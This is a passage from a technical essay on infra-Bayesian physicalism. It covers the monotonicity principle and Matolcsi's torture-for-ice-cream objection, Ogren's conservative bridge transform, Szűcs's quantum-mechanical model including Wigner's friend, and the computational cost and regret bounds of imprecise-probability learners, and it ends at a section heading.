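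In an example from David Matolcsi, an agent can create a new person and torture him for a hundred years, and in return a child gets an ice cream. Let T be the computation of the torture and I the computation of the child getting the ice cream. The agent has a loss of 0.9 if the world runs T, plus a loss of 0.1 if it does not run I, so the torture matters nine times as much as the ice cream.

| What seems to run | Loss | Worst loss if more may be running |
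|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| I only | 0 | 0.9 |
| T only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the agent accepts the offer, the world certainly runs both T and I, for a loss of 0.9. If it refuses, it has no reason to think that either runs, but either still could. The worst case is then that T runs without I, for a loss of 1.0, so the agent accepts.

The last column comes from a general rule, Proposition 3.1 of the 2021 post. For any loss function L, define

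L_max(y, α) = max over all sets β with y ∈ β ⊆ α of L(y, β).

A smaller set of manifest facts means that more is running, so L_max is the worst loss the agent could have if the world ran everything it seems to run and possibly more. Kosoy and Appel proved that L and L_max always have the same worst-case expected loss, so an agent with the loss function L behaves exactly like an agent with L_max. L_max also never rises when more is run. They concluded that one might as well require this of every loss function, and called this requirement the monotonicity principle.

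#### Two rooms

Kosoy explained the principle to a reader with an example that needs no mathematics beyond inequalities. A selfish agent cares only about the experience of being in a red room and the experience of being in a green room. It has no memory, so it can't experience moving from one room to the other. Let R be the program for its decision in the red room and G its decision in the green room. Ignoring complications such as facts that connect the two programs, there are four cases: the universe runs neither (α_∅), only R (α_R), only G (α_G), or both (α_RG). The monotonicity principle requires that

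- L(α_∅) ≥ L(α_R)
- L(α_∅) ≥ L(α_G)
- L(α_R) ≥ L(α_RG)
- L(α_G) ≥ L(α_RG)

Running neither program has to be the worst case and running both has to be the best. The principle allows the agent to prefer either room. For example, an agent that likes green much more than red could have losses of 1 for neither, 0.8 for red only, 0.3 for green only and 0.3 for both. But if the loss for both were 0.4, adding the red room to the green one would make the outcome worse for the agent, which violates the fourth inequality.

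The reader wondered whether the principle sets a baseline, with the agent's real preferences added on top. Kosoy replied that it only constrains the final loss function, and that the agent can care about anything as long as the inequalities hold. She noted that one could add up the values of the programs that run, but considered counting only the best-off copy less extreme.

### No world worse than nothing

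For a selfish agent, the principle makes death the worst possible outcome, and creating more copies of the agent can never be harmful. For an agent with other goals, nothing can be worse than the destruction of everything it cares about. Adding a world that has no contact with this one can't make things worse either, even if that world contains only misery. Kosoy told Filan that the principle was "the weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework".

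Most people don't have preferences like this. They can imagine lives worse than no life, and worlds it would be better not to create. When a reader asked how the theory could then describe humans, Kosoy's short answer was that she didn't know.

The principle allows the agent to be indifferent to whether many programs run. Suppose a computer has room for only one program, and the agent's loss is 0.2 if the world runs a happy life, but 1 if it runs only a miserable life or nothing. The agent will run the happy life. Kosoy suggested that this might account for some of our dislike of bad outcomes. The universe can run only so many computations, so running others leaves less room for the ones we value. But this limit gives the agent no reason to avoid misery on a computer that would otherwise stand idle. It also doesn't help in Matolcsi's example, where the torture and the ice cream come together.

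### The same conclusion without physicalism

Matolcsi argued in April 2023 that the problem lies in infra-Bayesianism itself, and that physicalism only makes it visible. His argument has two premises, does not need the bridge transform, and applies to any infra-Bayesian agent that cares about events it does not observe.

The first premise is that torturing several perfect copies of one person in exactly the same way is less bad than torturing the same number of different people. More precisely, the badness grows more slowly than the number of copies. Matolcsi and Kosoy, who holds that further copies make no difference at all, both point to computers that do every calculation twice.

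The second premise is that the agent assumes the worst about everything it has no information about, so Matolcsi's agent assumes that the inside of every quark is full of copies of every possible suffering.

Suppose the badness grows with the square root of the number of copies, and the agent assumes that a trillion copies of this torture already exist. One more then adds only about one two-millionth as much badness as the first. The ice cream keeps its full value, because the worst case contains no hidden copies of the child enjoying it, which would be good. The agent therefore accepts the offer, and would accept it for a much smaller treat.

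Matolcsi contrasted this with an ordinary Bayesian who thinks the universe is vast. This Bayesian would expect many hidden tortures and many hidden ice creams, with no reason to expect more of either, so it would still refuse. The problem comes from the asymmetry between the good and the bad that the physicalist agent imagines. Making badness grow in proportion to the number of copies could avoid it, but physicalism can't do that without major changes, since α does not record how many copies there are.

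Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything to be simulated anywhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism allows this because doing so gives the theory natural mathematical properties when a more detailed description replaces a coarser one. She conjectured that these properties matter for learning, but nobody knows whether they are necessary.

This is a good reply for ordinary infra-Bayesian agents, because they need only a little confidence that nothing is hidden. Suppose the agent from the table gives weight w to a hypothesis under which nothing is hidden, and the rest to one under which anything might be. Accepting the offer has a loss of 0.9 under both. Refusing has a loss of 0.1w + 1.0(1 − w) = 1 − 0.9w, so the agent refuses whenever w is above 1/9. Matolcsi's agent therefore accepts only if it gives almost no credence to the idea that quarks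 are empty. But the original bridge transform excludes every hypothesis under which nothing is hidden. This fixes w at 0, so the reply does not help a physicalist agent.

One commenter proposed changing the worst-case rule instead. Random damage makes most places worse, which justifies pessimism, but it would improve a place carefully designed to cause suffering. The commenter suggested giving a utility of zero to the state that random disturbances eventually lead to, and having the worst case move every outcome towards zero. Places designed to cause suffering would then tend to fall apart, as cities do. The commenter did not know how this would affect the theory's proofs.

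### Four ways to respond

Kosoy and Appel listed four possible responses in 2021, roughly in order of plausibility.

They thought it most likely that perfect physicalists have to obey the principle and that humans are not perfect physicalists. Our ancestors had no need to be, and people took centuries to stop treating the human mind as something special in the universe. Describing humans might then require a theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe, including an account of which of several copies "I" will experience. Kosoy later sketched one version, which she calls a transcartesian agent. Each of its hypotheses also has to identify the history of one particular person in the physical world. The loss can depend directly on that history, so it doesn't have to obey the monotonicity principle. But the agent needs bridge rules for that person, which make its hypotheses more complex.

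Alternatively, the formalism might be flawed. Kosoy and Appel had already noticed an easy fix, keeping only the maximal contributions in the bridge transform, those in which as few computations run as the hypothesis permits. But this would break the agreement between coarse and detailed descriptions, and they expected it to impair the agent's learning in some way.

They also considered that death is irreversible, so an agent never experiences it and should remain uncertain about what follows. A reasonable prior would give some probability to an afterlife. For example, suppose death has a loss of 1 if nothing follows and 0.2 if there is a pleasant afterlife, and the agent gives the afterlife a probability of 0.1. Its expected loss from death is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, so it would rather die than go through something with a loss of 0.95. On this view, people who consider some lives worse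 than death are just unsure that death is the end. This preserves the principle by attributing to people a belief that many of them would deny having.

The last option was to endorse the consequences. Kosoy has sometimes been willing to do so, arguing that an agent would not create much suffering because it would lose the opportunity to create happiness instead. Matolcsi strongly opposes this kind of reasoning. In the comments on the 2021 post, Kosoy added some stranger ideas, for example that people in a hell might have no experiences.

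A year after publication, she still called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and every solution she knew required accepting something strange.

### Hypotheses that can exclude a program

Kosoy then found a modification that removes the principle and sketched it in a short online note. Marcus Ogren worked it out in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* in April 2025, and credits her with the mathematics.

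The main change is in what counts as a hypothesis. In the revised theory, a computationalist hypothesis Λ is an ultracontribution directly on pairs (y, α), without any physical states. It has to meet two conditions, which resemble those of the bridge transform:

1. Λ gives weight only to pairs in which y is a member of α.
2. For every map s from Γ to Γ, take any contribution in Λ, move the weight of each pair (y, α) to (s(y), α), and delete the weight wherever s(y) is not a member of α. The result is again in Λ.

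For example, let Γ contain three computational universes, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose Λ contains a contribution with all its weight on (1, {1, 2, 3}). The physical world does not depend on which of the three is correct, so Λ also has to allow (2, {1, 2, 3}) and (3, {1, 2, 3}). But Λ can give all its weight to (1, {1}), because there the physical world depends on which universe is correct. An agent therefore cannot be certain that 7 × 9 = 63 in a world where nothing calculates 7 × 9.

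Kosoy gave two rough readings of the second condition. If the output of one program determines whether another runs, the world has to run the first program too. And if two programs are logically equivalent, the world runs either both or neither.

The original theory also required beliefs to stay unchanged when the agent applied the bridge transform to them again and discarded the extra copy of α. This forced the beliefs to allow every smaller set α, which led to the monotonicity principle. A computationalist hypothesis does not have to allow smaller sets, so it can rule out that a program runs.

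### The conservative bridge transform

Agents still need a way to get such a hypothesis from physics. Ogren calls the original operation the liberal bridge transform and defines a conservative one, CBr, which starts from the same physicalist hypothesis Θ and has four steps.

- Apply the liberal transform to obtain Br(Θ).
- Keep only the maximal contributions. A contribution is maximal if no other contribution in Br(Θ) can be reached from it by moving weight to larger sets α or by adding weight.
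- Apply every map s to these contributions, again deleting the weight wherever s(y) is not a member of α, and add the results.
- Add all mixtures, limit points and smaller contributions, so that the result is an ultracontribution.

The second step is the easy workaround from 2021. The third step ensures that the result is a computationalist hypothesis once the agent discards the physical states.

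Suppose an agent has total uncertainty about whether a program returns 0 or 1, and a screen stays blank either way. The liberal transform allows both α = {0, 1}, where the world does not run the program, and the smaller sets {0} and {1}, where it does. Only contributions with all their weight on {0, 1} are maximal, so the conservative transform makes the agent certain that the world does not run the program. Kosoy describes this as assuming that a program does not run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

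In Matolcsi's example, an agent that uses the conservative transform no longer considers what quarks might contain unless its hypothesis includes those contents. It refuses the offer because refusing has a loss of 0.1 and accepting has a loss of 0.9. A selfish agent's loss can also now depend on all its copies, not just the best-off one, so it can object to having a copy in the red room even when it has another in the green room.

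Ogren proved several properties of the new definitions. Like the original transform, the conservative one is idempotent. It returns any computationalist hypothesis unchanged, so it can produce all of them, including those that exclude certain programs. Any mixture of computationalist hypotheses is also computationalist, and so is the intersection of any number of them. Under the original requirement, an intersection of computationalist hypotheses may not be computationalist.

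Another result makes one of Kosoy's rough readings precise. Suppose that, under some hypothesis, one program runs exactly when a second returns 0. If the second program has only two possible outputs, the world must run it. If it has more, the world may run it only partly, since the physical state need only reveal whether the output is 0. Ogren considers these results unsurprising and takes them as weak evidence that computationalist hypotheses are a natural concept. That seems fair, since a definition that failed such tests would be suspect, but many definitions would pass.

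### What the revision gives up

Under the liberal transform, a more informative hypothesis always gives a more informative belief about programs. The conservative transform doesn't have this property, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a small counterexample. In it, Γ contains two computational universes, 1 and 2, and Φ contains a single physical state. If the agent has total uncertainty, the conservative transform gives weight only to α = {1, 2}, so the agent believes that the world does not run the program that distinguishes the two universes. If a more informative hypothesis allows only universe 1, the transform gives weight only to α = {1}, so the agent believes that the world does run the program, which it had previously ruled out.

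This case is not very worrying. An agent can hardly be certain of a program's output unless something has computed it, so it makes sense that the program now counts as running. The case of a more detailed physical description is harder to justify. In the example of the computer that shows the output of r₁ on its screen and the output of r₂ on a light at the back, suppose the agent's loss is 1 if the world runs r₂ and 0 otherwise.

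| What the hypothesis describes | Liberal transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| The screen only | 1 | 0 |
| The screen and the light | 1 | 1 |

The description of the screen is incomplete but true. Under the liberal transform, its loss of 1 is a safe estimate, because adding detail can never raise the loss. Under the conservative transform, the same description gives a loss of 0, but the real loss is 1. An agent that uses the conservative transform therefore loses the guarantee that infra-Bayesianism offers for incomplete hypotheses.

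The problem affects only agents that want some program not to run. If a loss function obeys the monotonicity principle, the two transforms assign the same loss to any given policy, because the worst case then always occurs at a maximal contribution and both transforms include every maximal contribution. So the revision changes nothing for the goals that the original theory could already handle. Agents with the newly allowed goals have to rely on their descriptions of physics to include everything they would hate.

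An agent doesn't have to take that risk under every hypothesis. Every belief that the original theory allowed still counts as a computationalist hypothesis, so the agent's prior can include some hypotheses under which a program certainly does not run and others that leave the question open. Whether the agent accepts Matolcsi's offer then depends on the weight w from before, which no longer has to be zero. The agent would still accept if w were 0.05 but refuse if it were 0.5. Nobody has yet defined a prior that would determine w.

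Kosoy still thinks the monotonicity principle reflects something true about learning, because even under the revision an agent can never confidently learn that a program is not running. She expects this to limit the guarantees that anyone can prove for agents with the new kind of goal.

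## A test case: quantum mechanics

In the examples so far, the physical states were easy to list. A screen showed 0 or 1, and a box was full or empty. Quantum mechanics has no such list of states, and Kosoy asked whether the theory could be applied to it. Gergely Szűcs answered in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which remains the most detailed application of the theory to real physics.

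### What counts as a physical state

Quantum theory describes a system by a vector, its quantum state or wavefunction. Each result of a measurement corresponds to a direction, and by the Born rule, the probability of the result is the squared length of the vector's component in that direction. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, can be in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. Measuring whether it is 0 or 1 then gives each result with probability one half.

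The Born rule gives probabilities for the outcomes of any single measurement, but no joint probabilities for measurements that cannot be made together, such as those of a particle's position and momentum. So one cannot treat a physical state as a list of all the particle's properties and use the rule to find the probability of each list.

If the wavefunction itself were the physical state, two policies that act differently after some history would lead to different wavefunctions, even if that history had a probability of one in a billion. Under the bridge transform, the world would then count as running the agent on every possible history, however improbable.

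The existing interpretations of quantum mechanics each have a way around this, and Kosoy objects to all of them in a comment on Szűcs's post.

- In the Copenhagen interpretation, the wavefunction collapses to match the result whenever someone makes an observation. This gives probabilities for what an agent observes, but not for anything else the agent might care about.
- In the many-worlds interpretation, nothing collapses and every result occurs in some branch of the universe. Kosoy argues that this leaves no reason to expect one result more than another, unless one borrows the Copenhagen probabilities. An agent could instead attach its goals directly to the wavefunction, but it would face an ontological crisis if it had formed those goals before learning quantum mechanics.
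- In the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation, particles always have definite positions, and the wavefunction guides them. Everything an agent observes then has to depend on positions alone. The theory also needs a preferred frame of reference, which relativity does not provide.

Szűcs takes a physical state to be a list of results for every measurement that anyone could make on the whole universe, at every time. The probabilities for each result follow the Born rule, but the agent has Knightian uncertainty about how the results are correlated. For instance, if two measurements each have the same two equally likely outcomes, the agent allows for results that always agree, results that never agree, and everything in between. The agent has this uncertainty even about measurements that one could carry out together.

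### The model

The agent consists of a policy and a memory tape. At each step it makes the same measurement on its environment and writes the result on the tape, together with the action its policy prescribes. The action then changes the environment's state in a fixed, reversible way.

The model has no wavefunction collapse. After the agent measures the qubit, the universe is in a superposition of "the qubit is 0 and the tape says 0" and "the qubit is 1 and the tape says 1". Policies are deterministic, but an agent that wants to act at random can measure a quantum coin in its environment.

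Γ contains one computational universe for each policy, and the agent is totally uncertain about which one is right. Together with the Born rule, this gives a physicalist hypothesis, and Szűcs applies the bridge transform to it. For a given policy and history, he then asks for the maximum probability that no copy of the agent saw that history.

If the theory agreed with the Copenhagen interpretation, the answer would be 1 − p, where p is the Copenhagen probability of the history. This requires the agent to have at least two possible actions, because with only one it would be certain of its own output and would therefore count as running on every history.

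### One qubit and two copies of the agent

Szűcs found that the two disagree, and a single qubit is enough to show it. The agent measures a qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and then takes action a or b, which changes only the record on the tape. Of the four policies, "ab" takes a after seeing 0 and b after seeing 1. It leaves the universe in the state (|0, a⟩ + |1, b⟩)/√2, and the other policies work the same way.

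Among all the possible measurements on the qubit and the tape together, one has the results "yes" and "no" with these probabilities:

| Policy | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| ab | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| ba | 0 | 1 |
| bb | 0 | 1 |

A "yes" is impossible under either policy that takes b after seeing 0. So if the physical state contains a "yes", that state determines what G does after seeing 0, and the world runs G on that history. Under the policy aa, the state contains a "yes" with probability 2/3, so the probability that no copy saw 0 is at most 1/3. The Copenhagen interpretation gives this a probability of 1/2.

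Other measurements lower the limit further. If no copy saw 0, the physical state must be consistent with ba or bb. The states that aa and bb lead to are perpendicular, so some measurement always tells them apart. That leaves ba. The best measurement for telling aa from ba gives a total variation distance of √3/2, so the limit is 1 − √3/2 ≈ 0.134, which Szűcs notes is exact.

By symmetry, the probability that no copy saw 1 is also at most 0.134. So the world runs both the copy that saw 0 and the copy that saw 1 with probability at least 1 − 2 × 0.134 ≈ 0.73. Szűcs's own proof uses a single measurement with three results and shows that the probability is at least 1/2. Under the Copenhagen interpretation, there is only one copy.

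This makes the theory a kind of many-worlds interpretation, except that a branch may be missing. The extra copies come from measurements on the agent and its environment as a whole, which nobody in the model carries out. If the physical states recorded only what is on the tape, the theory would give exactly the Copenhagen probabilities. Szűcs thinks the disagreement with those probabilities may also disappear as the number of possible actions grows, but has not proved it.

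### How large the gap can be

Theorem 4.19 of the post limits the disagreement. Let p be the Copenhagen probability of an event, meaning any set of complete histories. The highest probability that no copy of the agent saw the event lies between two bounds:

1 − √(p(2 − p)) ≤ highest probability that no copy saw it ≤ 1 − p.

| Copenhagen probability of the event | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
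| 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.859 | 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9986 | 0.999999 |

The upper bound follows from the case where the physical states record only the tape, which gives 1 − p. A more detailed description can only add programs, so it cannot raise this number.

For the lower bound, Szűcs compares the agent's policy with one that differs only after the event has happened. The two policies lead to states that share a component of squared length 1 − p and whose remaining components are perpendicular. For any measurement, the total variation distance between the outcome distributions under the two policies is therefore at most √(1 − (1 − p)²) = √(p(2 − p)). Because the agent assumes nothing about correlations between measurements, they may all fail to distinguish the policies on the same occasions. On those occasions, no copy of the agent needs to have seen the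 event.

For science, it matters that very improbable events stay improbable. Suppose an agent measures 1,000 qubits, each equally likely to give 0 or 1. The Copenhagen probability of seeing 600 or more ones is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. According to the theorem, the hypothesis never requires the probability that some copy sees this to exceed about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. This bound is far larger than the Copenhagen probability but still tiny, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of qubits grows. Kosoy concludes that any statistical test an agent can run will, in the limit, confirm the Copenhagen probabilities for all its copies.

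One difference remains for incomplete histories. In the Copenhagen interpretation, the probability of a partial history is the sum of the probabilities of its continuations. In Szűcs's model, the world may be more certain to run the agent on a partial history than on any continuation of it. He loosely describes this as branches "disappearing" and leaves open how to interpret it.

### Losses in the long run

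A selfish physicalist agent counts only its best-off copy, so it is more optimistic than a Copenhagen agent. If seeing 0 has a loss of 0 and seeing 1 has a loss of 1, the Copenhagen agent's expected loss for the single qubit is 0.5. The physicalist's is 0.134, the highest probability that no copy saw 0.

Repeating the measurement does not help, because a qubit that has given 0 once keeps giving 0. The first result therefore determines the loss at every later step, and the gap grows in proportion to time.

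The gap closes if the agent can always get from any state of the environment to any other. Szűcs proved that the lowest achievable loss per step is then the same in the long run under both rules, and that a policy that is best under one rule is close to best under the other. Over a long time, an agent is very unlikely to do much better than the best policy's average, whatever policy it follows. The event "some copy was much luckier than that" therefore has a tiny p, so by Theorem 4.19 it can lower the physicalist's loss only slightly.

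The condition is less restrictive than it looks. If the environment is finite and the agent's measurement fully determines its state, repeating an action often enough brings the environment arbitrarily close to where it started. The agent can therefore undo any move it can make. Only the first observation can permanently confine the agent to one part of the environment, and even then the two rules recommend the same policies in the long run, although they assign different losses. This reversibility simplifies the proof, but it means that the model has no traps, or irreversible mistakes.

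### Wigner's friend

The Copenhagen interpretation does not define exactly what counts as an observation. Eugene Wigner illustrated this with a thought experiment in which a friend measures a particle's spin in a sealed laboratory. The friend sees a definite result. Wigner, who stands outside and treats the whole laboratory as a quantum system, describes it as a superposition of "up, and the friend saw up" and "down, and the friend saw down".

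Baumann and Brukner (2019), in *Wigner's friend as a rational agent*, turned this into a disagreement that the friend can check. Wigner measures whether the laboratory is in exactly the superposition he expects, and gets "+" with probability 1. A friend who has seen "up" and collapses the state accordingly expects "+" with probability 1/2.

She writes her prediction on paper and passes it outside. She would have written the same thing after seeing "down", so the paper does not reveal her result and the superposition remains. Wigner's measurement does not disturb it either, so the two can repeat the procedure as often as they like. When the friend compares her prediction with Wigner's record, she finds that she was wrong. If the particle has d possible results instead of two, she expects "+" with probability only 1/d, but Wigner still gets "+" every time.

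Szűcs extends the story by letting the friend choose an action after her measurement, with a loss that depends only on what Wigner then sees. The following numbers illustrate how this works. The friend can do a or b. Wigner's measurement has three possible results:

- "+", the superposition (|↑, a⟩ + |↓, a⟩)/√2, with a loss of 0;
- "−", the superposition (|↑, a⟩ − |↓, a⟩)/√2, with a loss of 1;
- "other", whenever the friend did b, with a loss of 0.3.

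| The friend's policy | Expected loss without collapse | Expected loss if her observation collapses the state |
|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always b | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| a after "up", b after "down" | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A friend who believes in collapse thinks that action a leads to "−" half the time, so she always does b. If there is no collapse, always doing a is best, because Wigner is then certain to see "+".

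Szűcs puts pairs of policies into Γ, one for Wigner and one for the friend. The friend's loss is that of the best-off copy of Wigner. If she always does a, the world certainly runs the copy of Wigner who sees "+", and her loss is 0. Szűcs reports that no other policy does as well, so the physicalist friend always does a. Her own measurement works like the one-qubit example, so the world probably also runs two copies of her, one who saw "up" and one who saw "down".

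This differs clearly from a theory with collapse, but other interpretations lead to the same choice. Baumann and Brukner point out that Wigner can tell the friend the state of the laboratory without destroying the superposition. The friend can then use one state for measurements on the particle and another for measurements on the whole laboratory. They list many-worlds and several other interpretations under which she could correct her prediction.

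*Respecting One's Fellow* (2020) goes further in defending QBism, the view that a quantum state expresses one agent's personal degrees of belief. It denies that standard quantum theory ever required the friend to predict from the collapsed state. So the thought experiment counts against a friend who applies collapse to her own laboratory, but it gives little reason to prefer physicalism to its other rivals. Physicalism's advantage is that the friend needs no special rule for this case, as long as her goals concern computations.

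### Objections and limits

One commenter on Szűcs's post denied that there was a problem to solve, arguing that Wigner and his friend disagree only about when the collapse happened and never about what anyone measures, so the Copenhagen interpretation is consistent if one treats it purely as a tool for prediction. That is a fair reply to Wigner's original story. But in Baumann and Brukner's version the friend's prediction is wrong, so anyone who uses the tool must know which state to use for which measurement.

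The same commenter questioned Kosoy's complaint about many-worlds, since the Born rule already gives weights for a superposition, although it is less clear how to weight branches that have permanently separated. Szűcs's model also assumes the Born rule for each measurement, rather than deriving it, and works out what follows for copies of the agent.

Another reader asked how ordinary probabilities could reproduce interference, the effect in which quantum possibilities cancel out. Kosoy replied that no theorem forbids this. Bell's theorem rules out only local hidden variables, which are definite values that influence one another no faster than light. It also assumes ordinary probability distributions and a single world, and Szűcs's model has neither. Kosoy thinks the model might be local in some sense, but knows of no strong reason to believe so.

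Szűcs acknowledges that the model is simple. Physicalism is supposed to remove the boundary between agent and environment, but here he draws it by hand. Γ contains only the agent's policy, and he stipulates how the universe depends on it. A realistic hypothesis would start from a description of physics with no agent in it, and derive the link to the agent's program from an account of how the agent arose, which he calls a "theory of origin". Nobody has formalised such a theory. He suggests measuring how much the physical world would change with the agent's policy, and how complex the agent's code is relative to the laws of physics.

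Other simplifications seem less serious. The agent cannot choose what to measure, and time is finite. Szűcs also uses the naive counterfactual, but his theorems also hold under the fair one. He expects the approach to extend to relativistic physics because it favours no particular measurement, but this is untested.

All these results use the original bridge transform from 2021. Kosoy calls them a milestone and says she had not been sure the approach would work. She also says they need to be rechecked for the 2025 revision, but nobody appears to have published such a check. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* mentions the quantum model only as an example of a small Γ.

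The revision's results give part of the answer. The probability that no copy saw a given history can only fall as more programs run, so it obeys the monotonicity principle, and the two transforms give the same result for such quantities. With any finite list of measurements, the highest value of this probability should therefore stay the same.

The difficulty is in extending the model to all measurements at once. Szűcs adds measurements to the list one at a time and keeps only the beliefs that remain after every addition. This works because, under the original transform, a longer list never contradicts a shorter one. Under the conservative transform it can, so the full model would need a new definition. The advantage of the conservative transform is that the highest probability that a copy did see a history would no longer always be 1, so it too could be compared with the Copenhagen probability.

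## What can be computed and what has been proved

Szűcs could solve the one-qubit problem exactly because its Γ contains only four policies. Problems with a larger Γ quickly become too hard to compute, which is one thing people may mean when they call the theory intractable. They may also mean that the mathematics is too hard to read, or that nobody has proved that a physicalist agent learns anything, and a faster algorithm would solve neither problem.

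### The cost of the bridge transform

With n programs that each output yes or no, the set Γ of computational universes has 2ⁿ elements. The manifest facts α can be any subset of Γ, and the definition of the bridge transform includes a condition for every map from Γ to Γ.

| Programs | Computational universes | Possible sets α | Maps from Γ to Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 16,777,216 |
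| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 | about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ |

The agent's own program adds many entries, because R needs one for every history. The agent that moves left or right and sees a red or green light has 5 histories if it moves twice and 349,525 if it moves ten times. With ten moves, the number of computational universes has more than 105,000 digits.

Cartesian agents share part of this problem, since one that compared every policy one by one would face a list of the same length. Practical learning algorithms avoid the list by assuming some structure, usually that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the agent's action. Kosoy and Appel suggested looking for physicalist hypotheses with a similar structure, in which the outputs of programs also affect each step, but nobody appears to have worked one out.

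There is no need to check the maps one at a time if a list of linear inequalities describes Θ, each limiting a weighted sum of the weights on pairs (y, x). A map moves the weight of each universe independently of the others, so the worst map for an inequality sends each universe to the destination that adds most to the sum. With three programs, finding this map takes 8 × 8 = 64 sums per inequality instead of 16,777,216 checks. The method is fast only if the list of inequalities is short.

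The sets α are harder to avoid. With five programs, there are about 69 billion pairs of a universe y and a set α that contains it, and a contribution can give each pair a different weight for every physical state. Kosoy and Appel's propositions offer some shortcuts:

- The agent can drop any program whose output follows from the others. If r₃ returns 1 exactly when r₁ and r₂ both do, dropping it cuts 8 universes to 4 and 256 sets to 16.
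- α can contain only universes that the hypothesis pairs with the physical state. In the example of the screen, y₂ belongs to 8 of the 16 sets, but if the screen shows 0, only {y₂} and {y₁, y₂} remain.
- For a hypothesis translated from a causal Cartesian description, there is an exact formula. Each destiny goes with the set of all policies that fit it, or with a smaller set, so no search is necessary.
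- The agent can ignore some programs and accept a rougher answer. If its loss depends on only three of five programs, leaving out the other two reduces 32 universes to 8.

Under the original transform, ignoring programs can make the worst-case expected loss too high but never too low. The conservative transform gives no such guarantee for incomplete descriptions.

Nobody appears to have published a program that computes the bridge transform, or a result on how the time needed to compute it must grow with the size of the problem. Kosoy and Appel noted in 2021 that they might need such a result to compare Cartesian and physicalist agents with limited computing time.

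A complete theory would also have to cover infinitely many programs. Kosoy first thought the definition would carry over given only a notion of which computational universes are close to each other, but this ran into problems. Her proposed version allows only maps in which each program's new output depends on finitely many old outputs and each old output affects finitely many new ones. For a finite list of programs, this restriction excludes no maps, so it does not answer Szűcs's doubts about using every map. Ogren has suggested looking for a list of properties that only one bridge transform could have. Such a list would be a better reason to trust the definition.

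### Learning when part of the world is adversarial

An agent can have a good standard for choosing and still be unable to learn which choices meet it. Learning theorists measure how well an agent learns by its regret. If total regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Ignoring constants, the average is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. Kosoy and Appel have proved bounds of this kind for infra-Bayesian agents that are not physicalists.

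The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms, and each arm pays out with its own fixed, unknown probabilities. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), replaces these probabilities with an unknown credal set for each arm. In every round, an adversary picks any distribution from the chosen arm's credal set, and its choice can depend on the whole history. The agent's regret is the reward that the best arm would guarantee if the agent knew the credal sets, minus the reward the agent collects.

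One of her examples is a town that times its traffic lights to reduce waiting. The residents' total number of leisure trips is steady, but the split between the beach and the cinema shifts with the weather, the films showing and even the timing of the lights. A hypothesis fixes the expected total and leaves the split open.

Her algorithm has four steps:

1. Keep a set of hypotheses that fit the results so far.
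2. Find the hypothesis in this set that promises the highest guaranteed reward, and the arm that it recommends.
3. Pull that arm until the average outcome rules out a substantial part of the set.
4. Discard the hypotheses that no longer fit, and return to step 2.

Either the outcomes will show that the optimistic hypothesis is wrong, or the agent will collect about as much reward as the hypothesis predicts. Kosoy proved that the regret over N rounds grows as √N, apart from logarithmic factors.

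The proof requires the credal sets to come from linear equations. A hypothesis may fix the expected number of trips, but it can't just give an upper limit. The urn with between 20 and 60 red balls does not fit this framework unless the agent receives more detailed feedback. The restriction matters beyond the proof, because Kosoy found that simple problems in which each hypothesis is an inequality about the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. She left the running time of such learners for later study.

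#### Which problems are learnable

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) dropped the linear equations and allowed any closed, convex set of distributions for each action. They asked which problems an agent can learn, where a problem is learnable if some algorithm's regret over T rounds grows no faster than Tᵖ for some p below 1.

Their answer uses the decision-estimation coefficient, which earlier researchers had defined for ordinary probabilities. The agent has an estimate of how the world responds to its actions. The coefficient measures how much the agent could still lose per round if the true hypothesis differed from that estimate by at most about ε, a difference it can hardly detect. Appel and Kosoy proved that a problem is unlearnable if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε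 and the agent can make good enough estimates, the problem is learnable.

The bounds are not tight. If the coefficient shrinks as √ε, the upper bound on regret grows as T^(3/4), while the lower bound is only about T^(1/2).

Sets of probabilities also make estimation harder. Suppose that under a true hypothesis, an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, and the actual average is 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis, but an agent that relies on it will expect 0.1 too much in every round.

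Appel and Kosoy's estimator avoids this with a prediction market, an idea they took partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis acts as a bettor, and an extra bettor profits whenever the estimated reward exceeds the actual reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the estimates were persistently wrong or too optimistic, one bettor would end up with more than the total wealth, which is impossible. The bound on the total squared error grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. If the bound is allowed a 1% chance of failing, it is about 12 for a thousand hypotheses and about 19 for a million.

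The theory has been applied to two kinds of problems. For Kosoy's linear bandits, the regret bound now grows in proportion to the number of unknown parameters instead of its square. The second kind is tasks that take several steps and then restart, with an adversary influencing each step. If a task has H steps, S states and A actions, the regret over T repetitions is of order H√(S³AT), apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). After a million repetitions, the factor that depends on T is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

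The algorithms are not computationally efficient. It is an open question whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T regret on the multi-step tasks. Such an algorithm exists for an agent that sees every move its opponent makes, but Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural here, because the opponent stands for the parts of the world that the agent can't model.

#### The first implementation

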